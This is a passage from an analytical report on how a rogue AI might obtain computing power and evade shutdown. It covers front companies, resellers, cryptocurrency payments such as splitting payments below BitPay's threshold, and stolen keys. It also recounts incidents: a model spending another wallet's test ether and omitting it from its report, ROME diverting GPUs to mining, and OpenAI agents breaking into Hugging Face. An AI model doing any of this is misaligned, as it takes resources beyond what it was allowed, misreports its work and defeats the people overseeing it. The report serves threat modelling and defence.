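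When the evidence is strong, the seller can switch the machines off within minutes. It can copy the disks first, which might show investigators where else the AI had accounts and where its money came from. Copying them before the shutdown matters because an AI that noticed an investigation could erase or move its files. Copies of the AI on other sellers' machines would keep running after one seller's shutdown, and an AI that had stored its files elsewhere could start again on new machines. Shutdowns would therefore work better if sellers first worked out which accounts belonged to the same AI and then acted together.

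The operator of a data centre that only houses a customer's own servers can cut off their power and network connection, even though it knows little about what the servers do. Nobody has a comparable way to shut off a machine in a private house.

A bank can refuse a payment or freeze an account, but neither step stops a computer. Many cloud companies charge at the end of the month, and some customers on long contracts pay part of the price in advance. If a bank froze a rogue AI's account on the second day of the month, the AI might run for another four weeks before anyone at the cloud company noticed the unpaid bill.

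## Resellers and front companies

Premise 5 is that a rogue AI has few ways to get around the compute sellers. One way is to have a reseller or front company act as the customer. People have already used both to get cloud accounts, internet addresses and possibly restricted GPUs.

### How an intermediary breaks the trail

Suppose a large cloud company rents 1,600 H100s to a hosting firm, which rents eight GPUs to each of its 200 customers. One customer is a rogue AI posing as a small software company. At $3 an hour per GPU, the hosting firm owes the cloud company about $3.5 million a month, and the AI accounts for half a percent of that.

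| Who keeps the record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's bank | A monthly payment to a hosting firm | What the payment bought |
| The hosting firm | The account name and the eight GPUs it uses | Who controls the account |
| The hosting firm's bank | Income from 200 customers and one large bill | Which customer uses which machine |
| The cloud company | The load on all 1,600 GPUs | Every customer except the hosting firm |

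The cloud company still has its usage records and can measure the load on the AI's eight GPUs as well as before, but it no longer knows who is using them. If the usage looks suspicious, it has to ask the hosting firm, which may not want to lose a customer who pays on time. The firm may also have an innocent reason to keep its customer list private, since the cloud company could try to win those customers. Cutting off the hosting firm would stop the AI, but it would also cut off the firm's 199 other customers.

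An intermediary can hide what the buyer bought as well as who the buyer is. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had acquired at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were bundled into multimillion-dollar contracts that went through uncredentialed companies. Anyone who saw only the payments would have had trouble identifying the chip purchases. Similarly, an AI could pay a software firm for a service that includes GPUs.

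A front company usually has only one real customer, who can write the company's records to match its cover story. A buyer can also use a front company to rent computing power from a reseller. Investigators then need records from both businesses to identify the buyer, and those businesses may be in different countries.

### The training company with no students

From January to August 2021, Charles Parks of Omaha, Nebraska, obtained more than $3.5 million of computing power from two well-known cloud providers without paying for it. He used it to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency by performing calculations that a cryptocurrency network rewards with new coins.

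According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), Parks opened numerous accounts under various names and company affiliations. Some used email addresses from two companies he ran, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC. He persuaded the providers to give him higher levels of service and let him pay later. He told one provider that he was building an online training company and wanted to serve 10,000 students at once, according to the department's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, but neither the company nor the students existed.

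The providers questioned Parks's data usage and growing unpaid balances, but he deflected their inquiries. The prosecutors' summary of the indictment dates the scheme to those eight months but does not give dates for the providers' questions, so it is unclear how much computing power he obtained after they first had doubts.

He received about $440,000 of computing power a month on average. At $3 an hour each, that would rent about 200 H100s, enough to run 25 copies of the trillion-parameter model at 4-bit precision. A false story and some company email addresses were enough to get him far more computing power than one or two servers provide.

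A bank would have had little chance of noticing how Parks got the machines, because an unpaid bill produces no transaction. His accounts revealed more when he laundered the proceeds, partly by splitting transfers to stay below reporting thresholds.

Failing to pay was also the weakest part of Parks's scheme. Each dollar of computing power produced less than 30 cents of cryptocurrency, so he would have lost money if he had paid his bills. A rogue AI with a better income could pay on time, leaving the seller only the usage record to question. That record might still have exposed a cover story like his, because a platform with 10,000 students would normally exchange a lot of traffic with them, whereas mining needs very little.

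He was arrested in April 2024, more than two and a half years after the scheme ended. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

### Internet addresses for scammers

Funnull Technology, a Philippine company that sold hosting, stood between cloud companies and their end users, as a reseller of GPU time does. In May 2025 the US government imposed sanctions on Funnull and its administrator, Liu Lizhi. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* describes how Funnull bought IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) in bulk from major cloud companies and sold them to criminals, who used them for fake investment websites. The Treasury linked Funnull to most of the cryptocurrency investment scam sites reported to the FBI. American victims reported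 losing more than $200 million.

Security researchers call this "infrastructure laundering", according to The Record's *Southeast Asian provider of ‘infrastructure laundering’ for scams is sanctioned by US*. A fraudulent site at an address belonging to Amazon or Microsoft benefits from the company's reputation. Funnull also generated many similar website names, so when a provider tried to take down a site, the scammers could quickly move to another name and address.

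It is less clear how Funnull paid for all this. The Treasury says Funnull bought the addresses, while the security company Silent Push says Funnull acquired cloud accounts illicitly, which in effect let the scammers host their sites for free. If Silent Push is right, the case is partly account fraud. Silent Push's *Numerous Western Companies May Still Need to Ban FUNNULL Admin Accounts* says the company had tracked Funnull since 2022, about three years before the sanctions.

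The researchers had an advantage they would lack with a rogue AI. A scam website has to be public to attract victims, so anyone can visit it and record its address, and victims also complain. A server running a copy of an AI doesn't have to offer anything to the public, and an AI trying to survive quietly would have good reason not to victimize anyone.

Some companies were slow to act even after the sanctions. Silent Push found that Liu still had accounts with PayPal, LinkedIn, GitHub and other services, under his own name or long-standing usernames. It traced them partly from details that the US government had published. Because many people share Liu's name, Silent Push could not confirm that he owned every account it had found. An AI that used a false name would be even harder to match with a published list.

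### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia hardware and rents out the computing power through data centres in South-east Asia. In 2023 it grew out of the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

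US authorities suspect that restricted chips may have gone from Megaspeed to China. Chinese companies may also have used Megaspeed's chips remotely, but US rules did not fully cover renting chips abroad until the November 2026 rule.

Officials have confirmed that they investigated Megaspeed, but not that the diversion took place. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges.

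On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. US suppliers now need a licence to sell to them and will probably not get one. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no evidence of diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

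The joint statement says the department found suspicious activity through its monitoring for chip diversion, but doesn't describe the activity. The New York Times later reported that some chips were still in their boxes when US officials visited a data centre run by Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in September 2024, according to a summary in UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*. The officials suspected that the chips might be on their way to China but had no conclusive evidence. Bloomberg also found gaps between the data centre capacity that Megaspeed declared and the amount of hardware it imported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*.

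Under a June 2024 agreement, Speedmatrix pledged equipment and other assets to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Apex could claim the assets if Speedmatrix failed to meet its obligations. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* traced the pledge through Malaysian corporate records. The investment firm Culper Research had drawn attention to the pledge that May and alleged that Alibaba might have financed Megaspeed's chip purchases through Apex. Culper's allegation calls for caution because the firm stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell.

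Documents that Reuters later reviewed gave the financing claim some support. According to The Business Times' *Megaspeed records reveal US$13 billion in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit*, they recorded $13.3 billion in the intermediary's contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware, including a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems in a transaction with Apex. The documents did not name the end users or show any hardware reaching China. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in breach of US restrictions.

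Megaspeed's parent is a Singapore company called Swiftdata. When The Straits Times visited Swiftdata's registered address, its reporters found an interior design firm whose co-founder denied knowing either company. The reporters could not reach Swiftdata's only director, who had joined Megaspeed's board in 2023 on the day Alice Huang left it. US agents interviewed Huang as Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025, so a check of the list of directors alone would not have identified her.

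Most of the public evidence comes from hardware and financing. Chips cross borders, which creates shipping records, and a company that advances billions of dollars wants a legal claim on the equipment. An AI that rented GPUs through a reseller would not import anything, and its rentals would probably be too small to need this kind of financing.

### What an AI would need from other people

An AI can write a convincing business plan, but a company still needs people to act as its directors and owners. A person usually has to open the bank account and sign the larger contracts. An AI that uses a physical office or its own servers also needs people on site.

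These demands grow with the size of the purchase. On a one-year contract for the fleet of 750 H100s, a customer who paid a quarter of the price in advance would hand over about $4.9 million and still owe $14.8 million, so the seller would have reason to check the company's accounts, trading history and backers. A new company with one unknown director might fail that check for ordinary commercial reasons. It could offer to pay the whole sum in advance, but then the seller might wonder where the money came from.

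Parks shows that sellers do not always check this carefully, since the providers let him run up large debts.

The reseller's margin is a smaller obstacle. If a reseller added 20% to the price of an eight-GPU server, the monthly bill would rise from $17,280 to $20,736, and the AI would have to earn $691 a day instead of $576. A reseller with a long contract might not charge more. If it paid $2.35 an hour for each H100, roughly the middle of the range for one-year contracts in early 2026, it could add 20% and still charge less than $3.

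Human partners are a more serious weakness because they can reveal the scheme. Parks was his own front man, yet he boasted in a 2022 YouTube video about a "really nice crypto script" that meant he didn't have to work for the rest of the year. In another Singapore case, an anonymous tip-off led to a fraud investigation into shipments of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). Someone who works for a rogue AI might report it out of fear or conscience, or because the police have arrested them for something else.

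A partner could also keep the money. The director of a front company has legal control of its bank account, and an AI would find it hard to take the director to court without revealing itself.

### Recruited and deceived partners

An AI could recruit people to run resellers and front companies, or deceive them into doing so. A recruit might sympathise with the AI, want the salary, or prefer not to ask questions. A deceived person might believe they are the local director of a foreign software company whose founders work remotely. Many honest companies now operate in much the same way.

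Scammers who were Funnull's customers often used invented identities to win people's trust online, and those who lost money through its websites reported average losses of more than $150,000. If strangers can persuade someone to hand over that much, an AI could probably persuade someone to accept a paid directorship. But the scammers needed only a small share of their targets to believe them, and the others could ignore the message. An AI that approached hundreds of possible directors would risk one of them contacting the police.

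A deceived director is less likely to tip off investigators, because they do not know the secret. But once an investigation has begun, they can still say who pays them, who sends their instructions and whether they have ever met that person, and they can hand over the messages.

A properly registered company with a deceived director would pass Egan and Heim's test of being a legitimate legal entity, because it is one. The seller would learn more by asking the director about the company's work. A director who could not explain why the company needed 80 GPUs would be a better warning sign than anything in the company register.

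The more computing power a rogue AI buys, the more it depends on people. It might need no partner to get a single server from a small reseller. To get 750 GPUs, it would probably need at least a director, a bank account and someone who could satisfy the seller's finance department. Front companies are therefore less likely to help an AI grow quickly than to help it survive.

### Checks on the customer's customer

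Sellers could ask whom each customer serves, much as the US proposal of January 2024 would have required for foreign resellers.

A check of this kind would probably have caught Parks. His companies existed and he ran them, so he could have passed an ordinary identity check. But he claimed to be serving thousands of students, and a provider that asked to see the courses or speak to a few students would have found that he had no customers.

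Funnull would have been harder to catch with paperwork because it was knowingly selling to criminals and could have given the cloud companies false customer names. The cloud companies would have had to check for themselves what was on the addresses they had sold. This is fairly easy for a public website, and outside researchers did it. A cloud company can't inspect a model on a reseller's GPUs in the same way without access to the customer's code or data.

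In Megaspeed's case, a check could have quickly found an important customer. Singapore's corporate records lead from Apex to Alibaba through a holding company in the Cayman Islands. A supplier that followed them would have learned that a Chinese group stood behind some of the demand, but not whether Alibaba was renting the computing power lawfully or whether any chips had gone to China. The supplier would also have needed to count the machines. Nvidia had already asked the server makers Dell and Super Micro to audit customers in South-east Asia and verify that they still had their servers, according to a report that Fortune cites.

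The Megaspeed investigation may make such questions more common in the chip trade. In The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), the law firm DTL predicts that suppliers will ask distributors and resellers for more documents about end users, and ask for them sooner.

A cloud company could compare the number of GPUs a reseller rents from it with the number the reseller's named customers use. If the reseller rents 1,600 GPUs and its customers account for only 1,400, it has to explain the other 200. Some might be spare capacity, which the cloud company could confirm by checking the usage records for idle chips. A reseller hiding a large customer would have the most trouble passing this check. A complicit reseller could still assign the GPUs to invented customers, so the cloud company would need to contact some of the customers itself.

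A rogue AI with a registered front company and a real director could appear on the reseller's list and pass the comparison. But its entry would link eight specific GPUs to a person. If other evidence later cast suspicion on those machines, investigators could question that person without first checking the reseller's other customers.

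## Payment in cryptocurrency

Unlike a front company, a cryptocurrency wallet doesn't need a director or a bank account. An AI that held cryptocurrency might pay for computing power without a human partner if it found a seller willing to accept that currency.

Cryptocurrency is digital money that works without a bank. A network of computers records every transaction on a shared ledger called a blockchain, which in most cases anyone can read. To hold cryptocurrency, a user needs a private key (a long random number that software can generate in a fraction of a second) and an address computed from it. A wallet is the software or device that stores the keys. Anyone who knows the key can sign payments from the address, and the network checks only that the signature is valid and the address holds enough money.

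An ordinary purchase of compute passes through a bank that has identified the payer, monitors the account and can refuse the payment. A direct cryptocurrency payment avoids these controls. A program that holds the wallet's private key can also pay at any hour without a card or a code sent to someone's phone.

The prices of bitcoin and ether, the two best-known cryptocurrencies, change constantly, so many sellers prefer stablecoins. These are tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The 2026 services for AI agents mostly use USDC, a stablecoin issued by the American company Circle.

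### Which sellers accept it

GPU marketplaces are the most obvious place to spend cryptocurrency on compute. Vast.ai takes cards through the payment company Stripe and cryptocurrency through BitPay and Crypto.com, according to its *Billing* page. According to *ClusterMAX 2.0*, SemiAnalysis' review of GPU rental companies, Vast.ai generally shows customers which country a machine is in but not which company provides it. An investigator trying to find the machine would therefore have to start with Vast.ai.

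Some general hosting companies accept cryptocurrency too. Vultr takes it through BitPay, and Hostwinds takes stablecoins through Stripe. Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, also accepts cryptocurrency. Its *Stablecoin payments* describes how customers can pay in USDC, including for services that charge by usage.

There appears to be no published figure for the total computing power these sellers hold. One marketplace, io.net, claimed more than 10,000 GPUs in over 130 countries in a March 2026 press release (The Green Sheet, *New io.net platform allows AI agents to purchase their own computing power*, 2026). If GPU rental makes up a tenth of cloud infrastructure spending, as assumed earlier, that spending would rent about 2.2 million H100s at $3 an hour. io.net's GPUs would equal about half a percent of that number, and probably a smaller share of the computing power, since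 a network of this kind also includes older and weaker chips.

That is still far more than a few copies of an AI would need. But a customer renting 750 GPUs would take up 7.5% of the claimed network, so the marketplace's staff would have good reason to notice it.

### Payment companies in the middle

A seller that accepts cryptocurrency often has a payment company collect the payment, and that company may check the buyer itself. BitPay says the law requires it to collect information about shoppers for any transaction that uses its service. Another firm, Sumsub, checks identities using documents, photographs and facial biometrics.

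BitPay requires an identity check only in some cases, which include purchases above $3,000 and all customers in the European Union, according to a 2025 copy of its *Compliance*. Dechert's *OFAC Action Against BitPay, Inc. Demonstrates Focus on Digital Currency Industry* lists the $3,000 rule among the changes BitPay made in response to a US sanctions investigation that ended in 2021. Buyers spending more than that amount had to provide photo identification, an email address and a selfie.

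An eight-GPU server at $24 an hour costs $2,880 for five days. An AI outside the EU could therefore pay every five days and stay just below the threshold, unless BitPay added the payments together. Payments for a gaming card rented at under $200 a month would be far below it.

An AI could submit forged documents or persuade a person to take the selfie. Even so, paying in cryptocurrency through BitPay can involve a more thorough identity check than paying by card when the compute seller does not ask customers to identify themselves.

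### Services built for AI agents

In 2026 several companies began selling directly to AI agents. Many of them use x402, a payment standard created by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Its name comes from code 402, which web servers can return to mean "payment required". Cloudflare describes the exchange in four steps:

1. The agent requests something from a server.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price and where to send the money.
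3. The agent pays and repeats the request with proof of payment.
4. The server verifies the payment, sometimes through an outside service, and returns what the agent asked for with a receipt.

The agent needs no account and no access key agreed in advance.

Alchemy, a company that supplies blockchain data to software developers, adopted this system in 2026. Crawford announced in *AI agents can now use Alchemy autonomously, no humans required* that an agent uses its wallet both to identify itself and to pay. The agent can start with $1 in USDC and top up automatically when the balance runs out. Alchemy requires no contract or approval, and Crawford mentions no identity check on whoever controls the wallet.

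In Alchemy's announcement, the agent buys "compute credits", which pay for blockchain queries, such as looking up a token's price or the contents of a wallet. An AI could not use them to run a copy of itself. The launch is good evidence that an agent can buy an online service without a person's help, but not that it can buy GPU time that way.

The *Agent Cloud* documentation from the marketplace io.net explains how an agent can search for GPUs, estimate the price, start a machine and extend the rental. The examples include an eight-GPU H100 server, which is enough to run one copy of the AI at 4-bit precision. If the account runs short of credit, the agent receives a bill that it can pay in USDC before trying again.

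However, the agent needs an access key from an io.net account. In October 2025, customers opened accounts by logging in through Google, Apple, X or Worldcoin (an identity project known for scanning people's irises), according to *Start Using IO Cloud*. A person could open an account and leave the agent to pay the bills until its money ran out. An AI might also be able to open one alone, since some of these logins take little more than an email address or a phone number to create.

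Conway Cloud, a marketplace described in Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, claims to let agents buy Linux servers and access to AI models with stablecoins, without an account, a KYC check or a human to register them. Conway also offers a template for an agent that monitors its own wallet, economises when the balance runs low and stops when it reaches zero. This resembles the self-funding systems that Qu and colleagues consider. Bankless cautions that nobody has verified whether the marketplace works at meaningful scale.

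Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected to the project, arguing that agents which "lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI" are a step in the wrong direction and that Ethereum should supply guardrails for AI. Others defended Conway as the kind of experiment that has advanced cryptocurrency before.

| Service | What an agent can buy | What the service requires |
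|---|---|---|
| Alchemy | Blockchain data | A wallet |
| io.net | GPU time | An account and its access key |
| Vast.ai | GPU time | An account, plus any check by the payment company |
| Conway Cloud | Servers and access to AI models | A wallet, if its claims are accurate |

### The agent that spent someone else's ether

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had paid a fee from a wallet it had no permission to use. This happened on June 26, during internal training of a research model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family, according to The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*. The model's task was to update a cryptocurrency trading prototype and publish some smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). It was working on Sepolia, a version of Ethereum for testing software.

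Publishing a contract requires a small fee, even on Sepolia, and OpenAI had not given the model a funded wallet. The model first tried to get free test tokens. When that failed, it wrote a script that generated addresses from recovery phrases developers commonly use. A recovery phrase is a list of words from which software can recreate a wallet's private keys, so anyone who knows the words can spend the money. The script checked 362 addresses, and the model used one that held enough test ether to pay the fee.

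In its recorded reasoning, the model considered whether using the money was ethical. It concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and that Sepolia ether was worthless, according to quotations in Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*. Its final report described the task as complete and left out where the money had come from. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the incident on September 25, three months after it happened. The company has since added safeguards against live internet access in such tasks.

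OpenAI redacted the amount, but the owner lost no money because Sepolia ether has no market value. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* puts "stole" in quotation marks, which seems fair. The recovery phrase was already public, so the model did not break into anyone's device or defeat any encryption. It was trying to finish the work it had been given, and it did not buy compute, copy itself or try to leave OpenAI's control.

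The incident shows that a model can look for money its developer did not supply, sign a payment with another person's key and fail to mention it afterwards. It does not show that the model would have taken real ether. One of the model's stated reasons for using the tokens was that they had no value, and that reason would not apply on Ethereum's main network.

The incident also shows a limit of blockchain evidence. Sepolia's ledger is public, so anyone could see the payment from the day it happened. However, the entry would have identified the wallet but not OpenAI's model, because a valid signature proves only that someone had the key.

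### Following money on a public ledger

Once investigators know that an address belongs to a suspect, a blockchain can give them more than a bank statement would, because the record is permanent, crosses borders, and can be read without a court order. On Bitcoin, for example, a payment that draws on several addresses usually means one person controls them all, so analysts can group addresses into probable wallets. They learn a name when the money reaches a company that has identified its customer, such as an exchange where people trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money.

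In 2021 the fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid hackers a ransom of 75 bitcoins. The FBI traced the payment on Bitcoin's public ledger, and the US Justice Department announced that it had recovered 63.7 of the bitcoins, then worth about $2.3 million. Tracing showed agents where the bitcoins were, but they could seize them only because the FBI had obtained the private key to the address that held them.

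Identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges are less useful against an AI than against an ordinary criminal. A thief usually wants to convert stolen cryptocurrency into money for rent or a car, and an exchange can ask for identification at that point. An AI that earns USDC online and spends it on GPUs might never need to convert it.

A compute seller that accepts cryptocurrency needs to convert it into ordinary money to pay for electricity and staff. Its addresses are therefore easier to identify than its customers' addresses. An investigator can also make a small purchase and see where the money goes, a method that academic researchers used in 2013 to identify many Bitcoin businesses. The investigator could then list every address that had paid a particular GPU marketplace. A bank can produce a similar list only for its own customers.

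Circle already checks the payout wallet of each seller in its Agent Marketplace, a public catalogue of services that accept USDC through x402, continuously against sanctions lists. Buyers need no account, but Circle could in principle use the catalogue to look for wallets that spend heavily on compute.

Payment arrangements can make such a list harder to build. The *Agent Cloud* documentation tells agents to take the payment address from each new bill and never reuse an old one, so an investigator might have to connect many addresses to io.net. A payment company can also collect money for many shops at the same address, and then only the company's private records show which shop each customer paid.

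A list of payers would also be only a starting point because, as with bank alerts, most of the wallets on it would belong to people with lawful reasons to rent GPUs. Regular automatic payments would not distinguish an AI either, since x402 is designed to make such payments routine.

### Freezing stablecoins

The company that issues a stablecoin can usually freeze it, but nobody has this power over bitcoin or ether. Circle, which issues USDC, can add an address to a blocklist in the program that runs the token, and the USDC at that address then cannot move. In August 2022 Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC at addresses linked to Tornado Cash, a service that the US Treasury had just sanctioned.

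Freezing a rogue AI's cryptocurrency could stop it faster than closing its bank account would, because many sellers that take cryptocurrency charge in advance instead of billing at the end of the month. At $24 an hour, $100 of credit would keep an eight-GPU server running for about four hours. When a customer's balance reaches zero, Vast.ai schedules their machines and stored data for deletion, so the AI could lose its files as well as its server.

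An AI that expected the issuer to freeze its USDC could buy a month of computing credit in advance, keep its money in several wallets, or hold ether and convert it to USDC only when a bill arrived. The issuer would also need a reason to freeze the funds, and like a bank, it cannot see what the customer is running.

### Mixers and privacy coins

A mixing service, or mixer, pools money from many users and pays it out to new addresses, so that an observer cannot easily match deposits with withdrawals. One mixer, Tornado Cash, runs as a program on Ethereum, and no company can simply switch it off. When the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, it estimated that people had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

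Privacy coins such as Monero hide the sender, the recipient and the amount of each payment. Some small hosting companies accept Monero directly. An AI that paid one of them in Monero would leave almost nothing for an outside investigator to trace.

However, most of the agent services described here charge in USDC. To pay them, an AI would first have to convert its hidden money, and the USDC would then arrive in a new wallet with no visible source. Egan and Heim list an unclear source of funding as a warning sign, and a seller or payment company could similarly treat the missing history as a reason to ask questions. It would be weak evidence of a rogue AI, though, because many lawful customers also value their privacy.

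### What terrorist groups found

The military wing of Hamas began asking supporters for bitcoin in early 2019 and boasted that the donations were untraceable. US agents traced them, and in August 2020 the Justice Department announced that the agents had seized 150 cryptocurrency accounts that moved money to and from the group. In April 2023 the group stopped taking bitcoin, citing the safety of its donors. A year later the US Treasury still judged that terrorists preferred traditional financial services.

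A rogue AI would have more use for cryptocurrency than most terrorists do. Its largest expense would be computing power, which some specialist firms already sell for USDC, whereas few of the people and shops that sold to the Glasgow plotters would have taken bitcoin. Hamas published a cryptocurrency address and appealed for donations, which gave the agents investigating it a place to start, but a rogue AI would not need to do this.

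### What the seller still knows

When a customer pays for computing power in cryptocurrency, the bank no longer sees the purchase, but the seller still does. The seller has the same usage records whether the customer pays by card, bank transfer or USDC, and can switch off the machines just as quickly. How much paying in cryptocurrency protects an AI therefore depends mainly on whether the seller checks its customers.

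A marketplace that identified everyone renting eight or more GPUs could accept USDC and still know who was responsible for each server. If a marketplace didn't check identities, it would know little more about a customer who paid with a prepaid card than about one who paid in USDC. Investigators could at least ask the card's issuer for information, while a payment from a new wallet might give them only the wallet's address.

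Requiring an account makes the largest practical difference. If a seller identifies customers only by their wallets, as Conway Cloud claims to do, a banned AI can create a new wallet and return within seconds. The seller could still refuse large orders from new wallets or compare new customers' patterns of use with the banned customer's. But both measures would reduce its sales, and a seller that advertises having no checks has little reason to introduce them voluntarily.

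## Stolen accounts and hijacked machines

An AI that steals computing power leaves no payment trail of its own, because someone else pays for the machines. In Bollinger and colleagues' scenario, the escaping model uses stolen credentials to get computing power before it pays for any.

An AI could use someone else's cloud account or AI service key, take over a poorly secured machine, or divert the machines it already runs on. A key is a string of characters that lets software use an online service, which then bills the key's owner.

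An AI with a stolen cloud account might be able to start GPUs and load its own files onto them. A stolen key to a company's model service is less useful, because it only gives access to answers from that company's model. An agent that already relies on such a service for its reasoning could use the key to keep running, but an escaped model could not use it to run a copy of itself.

### The trade in stolen AI access

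People committed most of the known thefts. In May 2024 the security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" for the theft of access to large language models (LLMs). *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described thieves who used stolen cloud credentials to try to reach models hosted by cloud companies. Their software could test credentials against ten AI services. They apparently meant to sell the access to other criminals while the account's owner paid for it.

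Brucato's figure of $46,080 a day is a calculated worst case, not a bill that anyone received:

500,000 tokens a minute × $0.016 per 1,000 tokens × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

The calculation assumes that the thieves use the victim's full allowance for one of Anthropic's models, day and night, in four of the cloud company's regions. The same money would rent 640 H100s at $3 an hour each. Brucato doesn't report an actual loss or how long the thieves had access. Their requests appeared in the cloud account's logs, and he advises other customers to check their own.

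Sysdig later raised its estimate to more than $100,000 a day for a newer model, according to CyberInsider, and counted over 85,000 requests on a single day in July 2024.

Some victims have received bills on this scale. Thieves used a stolen key to run up $82,000 in charges in two days for a three-person company in Mexico. The company asked Google for relief, but Maruccia reports that Google had not offered any. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* relays a case from the security researchers Unit 42 in which the charges reached nearly $1 million before the victim stopped them. Unit 42 also found that criminals used stolen keys in resale services within minutes.

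If thieves resell stolen access, investigators can also look for them through their customers' payments. An AI that used the stolen access itself would have no customers, so there would be no such payments to trace.

By 2026 some thieves were using models on other people's computers, where there is no account to bill. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes an intruder who found an unsecured server running Ollama, a popular program for using AI models on local machines. The intruder used the server for about eight and a half hours on June 12 and six and a half on June 14. Its model made the decisions for an automated hacking tool, which the intruder was apparently still developing and had aimed only at practice machines.

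Clark gives no sum for this theft because the server had no usage limit and produced no invoice. Sysdig saw the theft only because it could observe that server. Researchers have counted about 175,000 Ollama servers open to the internet, in more than 130 countries, and Clark points out that an owner who has left a server open is usually not watching it.

Many of these servers are probably too small to run the trillion-parameter model used as an example earlier. Three of the four open models that the hacking tool requested had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the fourth had 70 billion.

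### The METR key

In March 2026, thieves stole a key from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine that held the key. The researcher had put the machine behind a login, but a flaw in the software silently disabled the login. Over three weeks, the thieves used about $600,000 of credit on publicly available models.

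That sum would rent nearly 400 H100s for three weeks, enough to run 49 copies of the trillion-parameter model at 4-bit precision. The thieves could not have used the stolen credit to rent GPUs, but the comparison shows how much AI use a victim can fail to notice.

The theft did not show up on a bill, because the model's developer had given METR the credit for free. METR's staff were used to running very large tests and to seeing error messages about usage limits, many of them spurious. The key had no spending limit, and at the time METR had no way to set one. Eventually the staff realised that the large increase in usage did not come from their tests. They traced it to the researcher's machine and revoked the key.

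METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can. Its experience suggests that a thief is hardest to notice when the victim's own usage is heavy and irregular, as it is at many AI companies.

### What AI systems have taken

*Let It Flow* (December 31, 2025), a paper by researchers linked to Alibaba, describes the clearest case of an AI diverting GPUs. The researchers were training a model called ROME on cloud servers to carry out programming and other computer tasks. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from those servers. Some of it was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

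The team first treated the alerts as an ordinary security problem, such as a break-in from outside. But the alerts kept recurring at irregular intervals over several training runs. The researchers compared the times of the alerts with the model's records and found that the model had started the commands that caused them. It had diverted some of its GPUs to mining, although nobody had asked it to and its tasks did not require it. In one instance it had also opened a connection to an outside machine, which could have allowed remote access.

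The researchers do not say how many GPUs the model diverted, for how long, or whether the mining earned anything. They describe the behaviour as a side effect of training and do not claim the model had a lasting plan. They were already paying for the GPUs, so a bank would have seen nothing new. Slower training and higher running costs would have been weak clues to the mining.

OpenAI's models later used outside machines without permission. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site lets developers share AI models and data. The agents launched the attack partly from a machine belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, which rents out cloud computing. Modal's chief technology officer said the customer had left the machine open to anyone on the internet, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during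 model testing* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the intrusion did not compromise Modal's own systems.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into a user's account on another service, which OpenAI has not named. OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test. They ran code for the attack on the Modal customer's machine, but none of these reports suggests that they copied a model onto it.

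OpenAI took weeks to discover what its agents were doing on its own systems. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) dates the agents' first unauthorised internet access to May 26 and OpenAI's discovery of it to July 4. A security monitoring tool had alerted the company on June 27, but Axios reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

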